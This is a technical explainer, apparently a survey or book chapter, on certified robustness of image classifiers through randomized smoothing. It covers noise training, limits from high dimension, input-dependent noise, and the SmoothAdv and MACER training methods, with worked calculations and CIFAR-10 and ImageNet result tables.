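Training on Gaussian noise helps a lot at low noise levels. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a clean-trained network at σ = 0.12, accuracy was 0% on one class and 100% on another. Gaussian training narrowed the range to 67–94%. They explain that compact classes have more of their training images near the boundary, so training noise pushes their regions outwards and partly offsets the shrinking.

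But the two effects do not always cancel. An example from Mohapatra and colleagues, simplified here with round numbers, has three groups of data on a line. Class A has half the data, all at 0. Class B has 40% of the data at −1 and 10% at 10. The noise level is 3.

- A clean-trained classifier might put its boundaries halfway between the groups, at −0.5 and 5. After smoothing, it is right on all three groups. The vote at −1 is close, with 59% for class B.
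- With noise in training, the copies of the groups at −1 and 0 overlap heavily, and class A has more data there. The best possible classifier returns A everywhere between about −2.5 and 6.0. After smoothing, A wins 68% of the votes at −1, so the classifier is wrong on four fifths of class B and right on all of class A.

Training on noise creates the disparity in this example. The example also illustrates a result in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020). Above a threshold that depends on the noise and the training data, a network trained on noise may be unable to fit its own training set, even if a clean-trained one could fit it perfectly. The network can produce fewer labellings of the training data, and the correct one may not be among them. Gao and colleagues offer this as one reason smoothing lowers accuracy. The restriction also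 makes accuracy on the training set a better guide to accuracy on new data.

Ordinary noise levels need not exceed this threshold. Along the line between two images, the noise has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. Two images at a distance of 4 are therefore eight standard deviations apart at σ = 0.5, and their noisy copies hardly overlap. The argument applies directly only where images of different classes are very close together. Elsewhere, the loss must come mainly from the difficulty of recognising new images under noise, which better training can reduce.

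Mohapatra and colleagues also tested whether the disparity came from approximating the training loss with a single noisy copy per image. With 10 copies, the worst class improved from 46% to 51% at σ = 0.5 and from 22% to 28% at σ = 1. Results were about the same with 25 copies but much worse with 50, when one class fell to 0% at σ = 0.5. They take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with training on noise. However, more copies only estimate the same loss more accurately, so the collapse is at least as likely to be a failure of optimisation.

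The evidence supports the claim that Gaussian training does not remove the disparity at commonly used noise levels, but it doesn't rule out that another training method could. Mohapatra and colleagues themselves call for noise adapted to the geometry of the data.

### What high dimension rules out

The certificates so far cover perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. Other norms model attackers with different limits. The ℓp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where the exponent p is unrelated to the probabilities above. As p grows, this norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker limited in ℓ∞ may change every colour value in an image by a small amount.

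A Euclidean certificate gives only a weak guarantee against attackers who can change every input value slightly. Changing all d input values by r gives a perturbation of length r√d, so a certified radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.5, this is 0.009 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. On a 224 × 224 colour image, it is about a third of a step.

Other noise distributions cannot do much better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each coordinate from any continuous, symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. When p_A is at least one half, the largest ℓp radius that the two class probabilities can certify satisfies

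r ≤ σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

For p above 2, the bound shrinks as the input dimension d grows, and for ℓ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d. At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, so the bound does not depend on d.

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all coordinates. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds e to every coordinate changes the sum by ed, so an e on the order of σ/√d can change the prediction. The ℓp length of this attack is e·d^(1/p), which is on the order of σ·d^(1/p − 1/2) and gives the power of d in the bound.

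Gaussian noise already achieves this dependence on d. At p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is about three times the Gaussian radius, so other noise of this kind could at most roughly triple the certified radius.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a more general limit, which covers every noise distribution and even schemes that use a different one at each input. Enough noise makes any classifier robust by making it constant, so they required the scheme to remain useful. For any two points at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must have noticeably different vote shares at the two points. If p_A exceeds one half by a margin that is small enough compared with this difference, the certified ℓp radius is at most

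constant × min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

The upper bound on the certifiable radius again falls as 1/√d for ℓ∞ but is constant for ℓ2, so p_A alone cannot certify a Euclidean radius that grows with dimension. The theorem does not imply that the Euclidean radius shrinks.

This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' argument that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise level and twice the certified radius. If every pixel becomes a block of four identical ones, the Euclidean distance between any two images also doubles. Yang and colleagues measure the radius relative to the distance between points that must remain distinguishable, and that ratio does not change.

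The larger noise level also keeps the ℓ∞ radius constant, since R and √d both double. Yang and colleagues' limit rules out a constant radius only for schemes that can distinguish every pair of points far apart in ℓ∞, including two images that differ in a single pixel. Images of different classes usually differ over many neighbouring pixels, so a classifier can do without single-pixel differences. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on this redundancy among neighbouring pixels.

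These limits concern certificates computed from class probabilities alone. Yang and colleagues point to a 2019 algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses more information about the base classifier and obtains larger radii, but is 100 times slower.

### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, changed the certificate by smoothing two smaller images instead of one. From each 2 × 2 block of pixels, one diagonal goes to the first image and the other diagonal to the second. Each half gets its own classifier and its own noise, and the method returns the class with the largest sum of the two probabilities. If the top class has probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the certified radius is

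R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

To change the prediction, an attacker must perturb the two halves by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The shortest overall perturbation splits this length equally between the halves, so the radius is the sum divided by √2. When p₁ and p₂ are equal, this is √2 times the radius that ordinary smoothing gives for the same probability, so the same radius needs less noise, for example σ = 0.18 instead of 0.25.

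However, each classifier sees only half the pixels. For a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over both halves, this loss exactly cancels the benefit of splitting. Neural networks did benefit in Xia and colleagues' experiments. With Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2%, and on 500 ImageNet images it rose from 48.4% to 52.0%. But the CIFAR-10 baseline was weak, since Gaussian training with four noisy copies per step reaches 50% without splitting the image.

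The bound on the Euclidean radius that Xia and colleagues cite, from a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues, is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of about p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound is about 5σ. Xia and colleagues present the method as a remedy for a radius that shrinks as 1/√d, but the bound falls in their plot because they set σ = 1/√d. Splitting the image raises the bound by a factor of √2 but doesn't change how it depends on dimension.

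### Noise that varies by input

A single σ is a compromise, because some images keep their class under strong noise and others do not. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the standard formula does not give valid certificates when σ is instead chosen to maximize each test image's radius. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 had reported radii computed this way.

The standard proof compares two Gaussians of the same width, one centred on the original image and one on the attacked image. If σ depends on the input, the attack may also change the width. At σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 27.7 from the original, nearly all within 1.4 of that distance. At σ = 0.45, they lie about 24.9 away. A base classifier could return class A for copies near the larger distance and class B for copies near the smaller one. At σ = 0.5, p_A would then be close to 1, yet an arbitrarily small perturbation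 that switched σ to 0.45 would change the prediction to B.

Súkeník and colleagues worked out the worst case for two different noise levels. The boundary is a sphere instead of a flat surface, and the permitted difference in σ is tiny in high dimensions. If the attacked image has noise level σ₁ and the original has a larger one, σ₀, no certificate is possible when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d))

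For p_A = 0.999, their slightly sharper version of this condition requires a ratio of at least 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. So a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 gets no certificate if any neighbour within the claimed radius has a noise level below about 0.477. In practice the two levels must be even closer, because these ratios apply to an attack of almost zero length.

They also built a valid method in which σ changes very slowly with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10, it improved on constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by making the sudden drop in certified accuracy at large radii (the "waterfall") more gradual, but it was generally worse at 0.5. It did not significantly change clean accuracy or the spread in accuracy between classes. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

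Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, allow large differences in σ by making it constant around each image. Apart from the name, their method has nothing in common with Xia and colleagues' split images. It has two stages:

1. A first network, the variance estimator, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This network is itself smoothed, with a fixed noise level at least as large as any on the list. CERTIFY gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change.
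2. A second network classifies the image and is smoothed with the chosen σ. CERTIFY gives a radius R_c for the class.

Every attacked image within both R_σ and R_c of the original shares its σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. Each stage gets half of the permitted risk of error.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each training image to compute a rough certified radius at every σ on the list. The soft training labels give more weight to noise levels with larger radii, so choosing a σ whose radius is close to the largest incurs only a small penalty. To enlarge R_σ, they added consistency regularization, which encourages consistent predictions across noisy copies. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the noise levels that the estimator selected.

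The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10,000 copies. All the classifiers use a diffusion model to remove noise before classification. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels in turn.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
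| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Predicted σ, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about six percentage points in each case. Predicting σ beats a fixed σ of 1 at every radius in the table, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to radius 1.25, even without fine-tuning. At radii above 1.6, the largest that a σ of 0.5 can certify with this sampling budget, predicting σ is the best method in the table. It takes 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

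On ImageNet, predicting σ from a choice of 0.5 and 1 certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. Multiscale certified 55.8%, 41.0% and 30.8% at the same radii. A fixed σ of 0.5 was better than both, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but it certifies nothing at radius 2.0. At that radius, predicting σ certified 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1 and 25.2% for Multiscale.

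## SmoothAdv: adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It keeps the cross-entropy loss of Gaussian training but computes it at an image perturbed to make the smoothed classifier perform poorly. The trained network's predictions are more consistent under noise, so CERTIFY returns larger radii. The theorem and the certification procedure stay the same.

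### Why attacking the training images helps

In ordinary adversarial training, for each training image x with correct class y, an attack searches within a distance ε of x for the image with the largest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the image the attack finds, instead of at x. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at x. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each colour value and moves the image in the direction that increases the loss. If the image is then more than ε from x, PGD moves it back to distance ε. Several steps find a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one.

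Cross-entropy gives a network little reward for raising p, the smoothed classifier's probability of the correct class, from a high value to nearly 1. Attacking the smoothed classifier during training compensates for this. For a linear base classifier with σ = 0.5, an attack of length ε = 1 lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by ε/σ = 2. The table shows how this changes the reward for raising p.

| Rise in p at the original image | Corresponding rise in p after the attack | Reduction in log loss without the attack | Reduction in log loss with the attack |
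|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.006 to 0.023 | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 0.095 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.009 | 0.32 |

The step from 0.99 to 0.999 now reduces the loss 35 times as much as before. A linear classifier is the worst case in the theorem, so the same attack harms a real network less, but the effect is in the same direction.

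### Attacking the base classifier is not enough

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the base classifier near the clean image, where its behavior has little effect on the smoothed prediction. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a distance of about 14 from it, while the attacks in these experiments move the image by at most 2.

Salman and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on CIFAR-10. One trained the network on the attacked images, and the other added Gaussian noise to them first. They tried four noise levels and four attack sizes and plotted the best certified accuracy at each radius, but did not give the values. SmoothAdv did noticeably better than both versions at every radius.

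All the methods in this comparison used two attack steps, and SmoothAdv used only one noisy copy of each image. It therefore differed from the version with added noise mainly by adding noise before the attack instead of after it. Its advantage must come largely from attacking the network at the noisy inputs that determine the vote.

### The loss of the averaged prediction

An attack on the smoothed classifier has to find one perturbation that works for many noisy copies at once. Counted votes give the attack no gradient to follow, so SmoothAdv attacks the soft smoothed classifier, which averages softmax probabilities. With η for the Gaussian noise and ε for the attack size, it looks for the image x′ within a distance ε of x that maximises

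−log E[F_y(x′ + η)]

This is the loss of the averaged prediction. Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested maximising the average of the losses,

E[−log F_y(x′ + η)]

and found that such attacks were not effective. The two formulas differ only in whether the logarithm comes after or before the averaging, but they direct the attack at different noisy copies.

Suppose an image has two noisy copies, whose correct-class probabilities are p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. The gradients of the two objectives are:

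- Loss of the averaged prediction: −(∇p₁ + ∇p₂)/(p₁ + p₂) = −(∇p₁ + ∇p₂)
- Average of the losses: −½(∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂) ≈ −(0.56∇p₁ + 5∇p₂)

The loss of the averaged prediction gives both copies equal weight, while the average of the losses gives the copy at 0.1 nine times as much weight as the other. If there are only two classes, the network already misclassifies that copy, so lowering its probability further doesn't gain the attacker any votes.

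Suppose the attacker can lower either p₁ from 0.9 to 0.4 or p₂ from 0.1 to 0.01. Only the change to p₁ turns a correct vote into a wrong one. It raises the loss of the averaged prediction from 0.69 to 1.39, while the change to p₂ raises it only to 0.79. The average of the losses, however, rises more with the change to p₂, even though that change flips no vote. It goes from 1.20 to 2.36, compared with 1.61 for the change to p₁.

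The softmax still only approximates the vote. Multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant before the softmax would move the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so their average would be closer to the share of votes. Salman and colleagues point out that this also makes the optimisation harder, and leave open whether it would improve the attack.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Salman and colleagues' paper disagreed about how new the objective was. One wrote that it seemed like correcting a bug in Cohen and colleagues' work. Another found it very close to Expectation over Transformation, an existing attack for inputs that undergo random changes, but accepted that the modification was significant after Salman and colleagues replied. Reviewers also noted that the contribution is empirical, since no theorem shows that this training must increase the certified radius.

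### One training step

For each image in a batch, SmoothAdv does the following.

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise, η₁ to η_m.
2. Run T attack steps, starting from the original image. Each step adds the m noise samples to the current attacked image, averages the m probabilities of the correct class, and computes the gradient of the negative logarithm of this average. It then moves the attacked image along the gradient and keeps it within ε of the original. With PGD, each move has length 2ε/T.
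3. Add the same m noise samples to the final attacked image and update the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss on these m noisy copies.

All the attack steps and the weight update use the same noise, which Salman and colleagues expected to stabilise the attack. The attack size starts at zero and grows to its full value over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). With T attack steps and m noise samples per image, the network processes (T + 1)m noisy copies of each image instead of one, which makes training slow.

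*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) states that the weight update minimises the average of the m losses. Only the attack uses the loss of the averaged prediction, so the update is ordinary Gaussian training on attacked images.

With one noisy copy of each image (m = 1), the two attack objectives are identical, because there is nothing to average. SmoothAdv then amounts to ordinary adversarial training on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks this way, so the choice of objective cannot explain the gains on ImageNet.

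### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Computing the exact gradient of the attack objective would require averaging over all possible noise. Averaging over m noise samples instead gives a biased estimate, though the bias shrinks as m grows. The bias arises because the gradient of a logarithm divides by the averaged probability, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With one sample, the expected value of the estimate is the gradient of the average loss over the noise.

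An unbiased alternative drops the logarithm, since the image that minimises the averaged probability also maximises its negative logarithm. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages, then gives

∇E[F_y(x′ + η)] = E[η · F_y(x′ + η)]/σ²

The right-hand side averages the noise vectors, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to the correct class at that noisy copy. Computing it doesn't require the network's gradient, which saves time and memory, and it works even with counted votes in place of probabilities. But Salman and colleagues found the resulting attack quite weak and suspected that the estimate varies too much between samples.

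A rough calculation supports them. When the probability is near 1, a single term is about √d/σ long, or 55/σ on CIFAR-10. The same property of Φ⁻¹ that gives the certificate limits the true gradient's length to about 0.4/σ. Even with 128 samples, the random error is about 4.9/σ, roughly 12 times the longest possible gradient.

The biased estimate gave the strongest attacks. Salman and colleagues tested it with 20 steps of PGD on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. With one noise sample, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, probably because the perturbation was fitted to that particular noise. More samples made the attack stronger, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128. They used at most eight during training, where each sample adds computation.

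### Why a heuristic attack leaves the certificate valid

PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and the softmax average only approximates the vote. Such weaknesses can make an empirical defence look more robust than it is, but they do not invalidate the certificate here, because the theorem holds for every base classifier and CERTIFY measures the finished network's votes. If the attack in training was too weak, the correct class gets fewer votes and the certified radius is smaller but still valid.

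The attack size ε is also a training setting, not a guaranteed radius. A network trained with ε = 2 may certify a given image at a radius of 0.3, at 1.5, or not at all.

### The results of 2019

Salman and colleagues used the same architectures as Cohen and colleagues and test sets of the same size. Besides PGD, they tried DDN (decoupled direction and norm), an attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the most damaging one within a ball.

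The CIFAR-10 grid covered noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, attack sizes of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, one to eight noisy copies, and two to ten steps of either PGD or DDN. The paper lists results for more than 300 of these 640 combinations. The ImageNet experiments used 24 networks, each trained with one step of PGD or two of DDN.

The tables give the certified accuracy (%) of the best network at each radius, starting with CIFAR-10.

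| Radius (CIFAR-10) | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv, pre-trained | SmoothAdv, unlabelled images | SmoothAdv, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 38 | 40 | 37 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
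| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

The ImageNet table also gives the clean accuracy of each selected network.

| Radius (ImageNet) | Gaussian, certified | SmoothAdv, certified | Gaussian, clean | SmoothAdv, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 56 | 67 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 45 | 57 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38 | 57 | 55 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 28 | 44 | 42 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 26 | 44 | 42 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 20 | 44 | 42 |
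| 3.5 | 9 | 17 | 44 | 35 |

SmoothAdv certified more images than Gaussian training at every radius. It also made lower noise levels competitive at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, at radii of 1.25 to 1.75, the best Gaussian-trained network used σ = 1 and had 47% clean accuracy, while the best SmoothAdv network used σ = 0.5 and had 53%.

Salman and colleagues also attacked Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their accuracy under attack was lower than the accuracy certified for SmoothAdv's classifiers. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, so SmoothAdv's classifiers were more robust, not just easier to certify.

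### How much the selection of networks matters

These tables make SmoothAdv look better than it is in two ways. Different rows may come from different networks, so one classifier may not achieve all the figures in a column. On CIFAR-10, each SmoothAdv figure is also the best of hundreds of networks, chosen on the test images, while each Gaussian figure is the best of four. Some networks score well on a test set by luck, which inflates the best score more when there are more networks to choose from. On 500 ImageNet images, the standard error of a single figure is about two percentage points. Luck may therefore have contributed to the leads of seven points at radius 0.5 and nine at 2.0, but it is unlikely to explain them.

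The CIFAR-10 table also understates the Gaussian baseline at large radii. It gives 7% at radius 2.0 and 4% at 2.25, but the same paper's appendix gives 10% and 8%, and Jeong and Shin report 10.0% and 7.6%.

Comparing single networks is fairer, so the next table shows individual CIFAR-10 networks smoothed at σ = 0.25. The SmoothAdv networks were all trained with ten steps of PGD and ε = 1, and differ only in the number of noisy copies, m.

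| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one copy | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 1 | 63 | 56 | 51 | 46 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2 | 70 | 61 | 54 | 46 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 4 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 48 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 8 | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 |

The network with m = 4 certified 56% at radius 0.5, only two points below the best in the grid, so most of the gain does not depend on selecting the best network. But it also trained on four noisy copies per image, and Sun and colleagues later reached 50% with four copies and no attack. The attack therefore adds about six of the 14 points gained at that radius. Its contribution is clearer at 0.75, where SmoothAdv certified 46% even with one copy, against 25% for Gaussian training.

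Jeong and Shin avoided the selection problem in their MNIST experiments by using one SmoothAdv configuration throughout and training each network with five random seeds. At σ = 1, the average certified radius was 1.779 with SmoothAdv and 1.618 with Gaussian training, and each average varied by only about 0.002 between seeds. In a single run, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.8%, while certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 10.8% to 22.2%.

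### Noisy copies, attack steps and attack size

Using more noisy copies mostly improves clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii, probably because an attack on one copy can exploit that copy's particular noise, while an attack on several copies needs a perturbation that harms them all. Training against the single-copy attack may therefore be harsher than necessary.

The number of attack steps matters much less. With m = 4 and the other settings unchanged, two steps of PGD gave certified accuracies of 72%, 64%, 56% and 46% at the four radii in the table, almost the same as ten steps.

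Training can also fail outright. In three of the PGD runs that Salman and colleagues list, certified accuracy was 9% or 10% at every radius the noise level allows, which is about what a network would score by assigning every image to the same class.

Attack size has the largest effect. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with two PGD steps and one noisy copy.

| Radius | No attack (Gaussian) | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
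|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 64 | 63 | 57 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 38 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
| 1.25 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

Training with a small attack lowers clean accuracy by two or three points and raises certified accuracy at nearly every nonzero radius. With ε = 2, clean accuracy falls by 19 points, but the classifier certifies almost half of its correct predictions at radius 1.75, close to the sampling limit of 1.9. Salman and colleagues say that clean accuracy sometimes drops slightly. The drop is small for many of their networks, but not for those trained with the largest attacks.

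SmoothAdv also changes the kind of errors a classifier makes, which clean accuracy does not measure. It makes close votes rarer, so the classifier abstains less often. For the CIFAR-10 networks selected at radius 2.0, both with σ = 1, Gaussian training gave a 29.5% abstention rate and 47% clean accuracy, while SmoothAdv gave 13.2% and 44%. The share of images that got a definite but wrong answer therefore rose from about 24% to 43%. Some of these wrong answers will also have sizeable certified radii, because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable.

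### More training data

Salman and colleagues also tried two ways of adding training data for CIFAR-10. For pre-training, they trained networks with SmoothAdv on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then replaced the output layer and trained all the weights for 30 more epochs on CIFAR-10. For semi-supervised learning, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and labelled them with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.

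Either method raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 and by four or five points at 0.5 and 0.75. From radius 1.25 upwards, neither added more than one point, and combining them brought almost no further gain. More data evidently helped the networks recognise more images, but did little to produce the near-unanimous votes that large radii require. Salman and colleagues report no results for Gaussian-trained networks with the same additional data, so it is unclear whether the extra images help SmoothAdv more than plain smoothing.

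Networks trained with SmoothAdv also gave good guarantees against attackers who can change every colour value slightly, despite the unfavourable conversion from Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.435 covers any change of up to 2 steps per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. The best network certified 68.2% of the test images at that radius, compared with 63.8% for the strongest earlier method, which also used smoothing and unlabelled images. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv certified 38.2% against changes of up to one step, compared with 28.6% for Gaussian training.

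## MACER: training on the certified radius itself

SmoothAdv raises the certified radius indirectly, by attacking the training images. In 2020, Zhai and colleagues introduced MACER (short for "maximizing the certified radius"), which trains the network to increase the radius directly. The radius has a simple formula, so MACER includes it in the loss and needs no attack.

### Splitting the certified error

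Choose a target radius ε, and let CR be the certified radius of the smoothed classifier g at an image x with correct class y. The classifier can miss the target in two ways. It may misclassify the image, or it may classify it correctly with too small a radius. The certified error is the sum of the two:

certified error = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and CR < ε]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent can't work with such terms, so each needs a smooth substitute. Zhai and colleagues wanted substitutes that are never smaller than the errors they replace, so that reducing them lowers an upper bound on the certified error.

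MACER uses cross-entropy for the misclassification term. A misclassified image has a correct-class probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.69. The cross-entropy would have to be multiplied by 1.44 to be a true upper bound on the misclassification error, but this would only change the relative weight of the two terms.

For correct classification with too small a radius, they used a hinge loss:

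λ · max(ε + ε̃ − CR, 0)

The loss falls linearly as the certified radius CR grows, reaches zero at ε + ε̃, and stays there. The margin ε̃ makes the loss an upper bound on the 0/1 robustness error, which is 1 when CR is below ε. In that case ε + ε̃ − CR is larger than ε̃, so with λ ≥ 1/ε̃ the loss is larger than 1.

### A radius with a gradient

A radius estimated from counted votes has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights normally flips no vote. Like SmoothAdv, MACER therefore uses the soft smoothed classifier. Let q_y be the average softmax probability of the correct class over the noise, and q_r that of the strongest wrong class. If q_y is the larger of the two, the soft certified radius is

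CR_soft = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_r))

The soft radius has the same form as the two-probability radius for counted votes. Salman and colleagues' short proof of the ordinary certificate also covers it, because Φ⁻¹ of an averaged probability obeys the same limit on how fast it can change. The soft radius is therefore a valid certificate, but for the classifier that averages probabilities rather than the one that counts votes.

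MACER multiplies the network's raw scores by a constant β before the softmax, which brings the radius computed from softmax probabilities closer to the radius for counted votes. If the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.60 on a noisy copy, β = 16 raises it to 0.998, almost a full vote. Salman and colleagues had warned that large values of β make the optimisation harder, but Zhai and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they applied the large β only to the robustness loss.

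### How the hinge limits the gradient

The slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as its input approaches 0 or 1, so when training maximises the radius, a few images classified with very high confidence could dominate an update or cause a numerical overflow.

The hinge prevents this by dropping images whose radius is already large enough. If ξ is the difference Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_r) and γ is the target on the same scale, 2(ε + ε̃)/σ, the robustness loss has a gradient only where ξ < γ. Since q_r is at most one half, Φ⁻¹(q_r) is zero or negative, so Φ⁻¹(q_y) must be below γ and q_y cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. The other classes share the remaining probability, so q_r cannot come arbitrarily close to 0 either. Zhai and colleagues used this argument to prove that both slopes are bounded.

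With MACER's setting of γ = 8 and two classes, the bound still allows q_y to reach 0.99997, where the slope is about 7,500. The softmax offsets much of this steepness before it affects the weights, because its own slope shrinks towards zero as a probability approaches 1.

### The loss and one training step

In terms of γ and ξ, the full loss for one image is

−log q_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[q_y > q_r]

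One training step works as follows.

1. Draw k noisy copies of each image in the batch.
2. Run the network on all of them and average the k softmax outputs for each image.
3. Select the images whose averaged prediction is correct, and find the strongest wrong class for each.
4. Compute ξ for the selected images.
5. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy of all the images plus the robustness loss of the selected ones.

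MACER's cross-entropy term averages the predictions before computing the loss, whereas Gaussian training minimises the average of the individual losses. With k = 1 and λ = 0, MACER is the same as Gaussian training.

| Setting | What it controls | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Noisy copies per image | 16 | 2 |
| λ | Weight of the robustness loss | 12 at σ = 0.25, 4 at σ = 0.5 | 6 at σ = 0.25, 3 at higher noise |
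| γ | Where the robustness loss stops | 8 | 8 |
| β | How closely the softmax resembles a vote | 16 | 16 |

For σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues first trained without the robustness loss, then set its weight λ to 12 after lowering the learning rate.

### One image, worked through

Suppose σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, and the averaged probabilities are 0.80 for the correct class and 0.15 for the runner-up.

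- Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.04, so ξ = 1.88.
- The soft radius is 0.125 × 1.88, or about 0.23.
- The robustness loss is (12 × 0.25/2) × (8 − 1.88), or about 9.2.
- The cross-entropy is −log 0.80, or about 0.22.

The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Soft radius | Cross-entropy | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | none | 0.80 | 0 |
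| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 11.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 2.7 |

Raising the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the cross-entropy by only 0.009 but the robustness loss by 2.3. MACER thus provides the incentive for near-unanimous votes that Gaussian training lacks.

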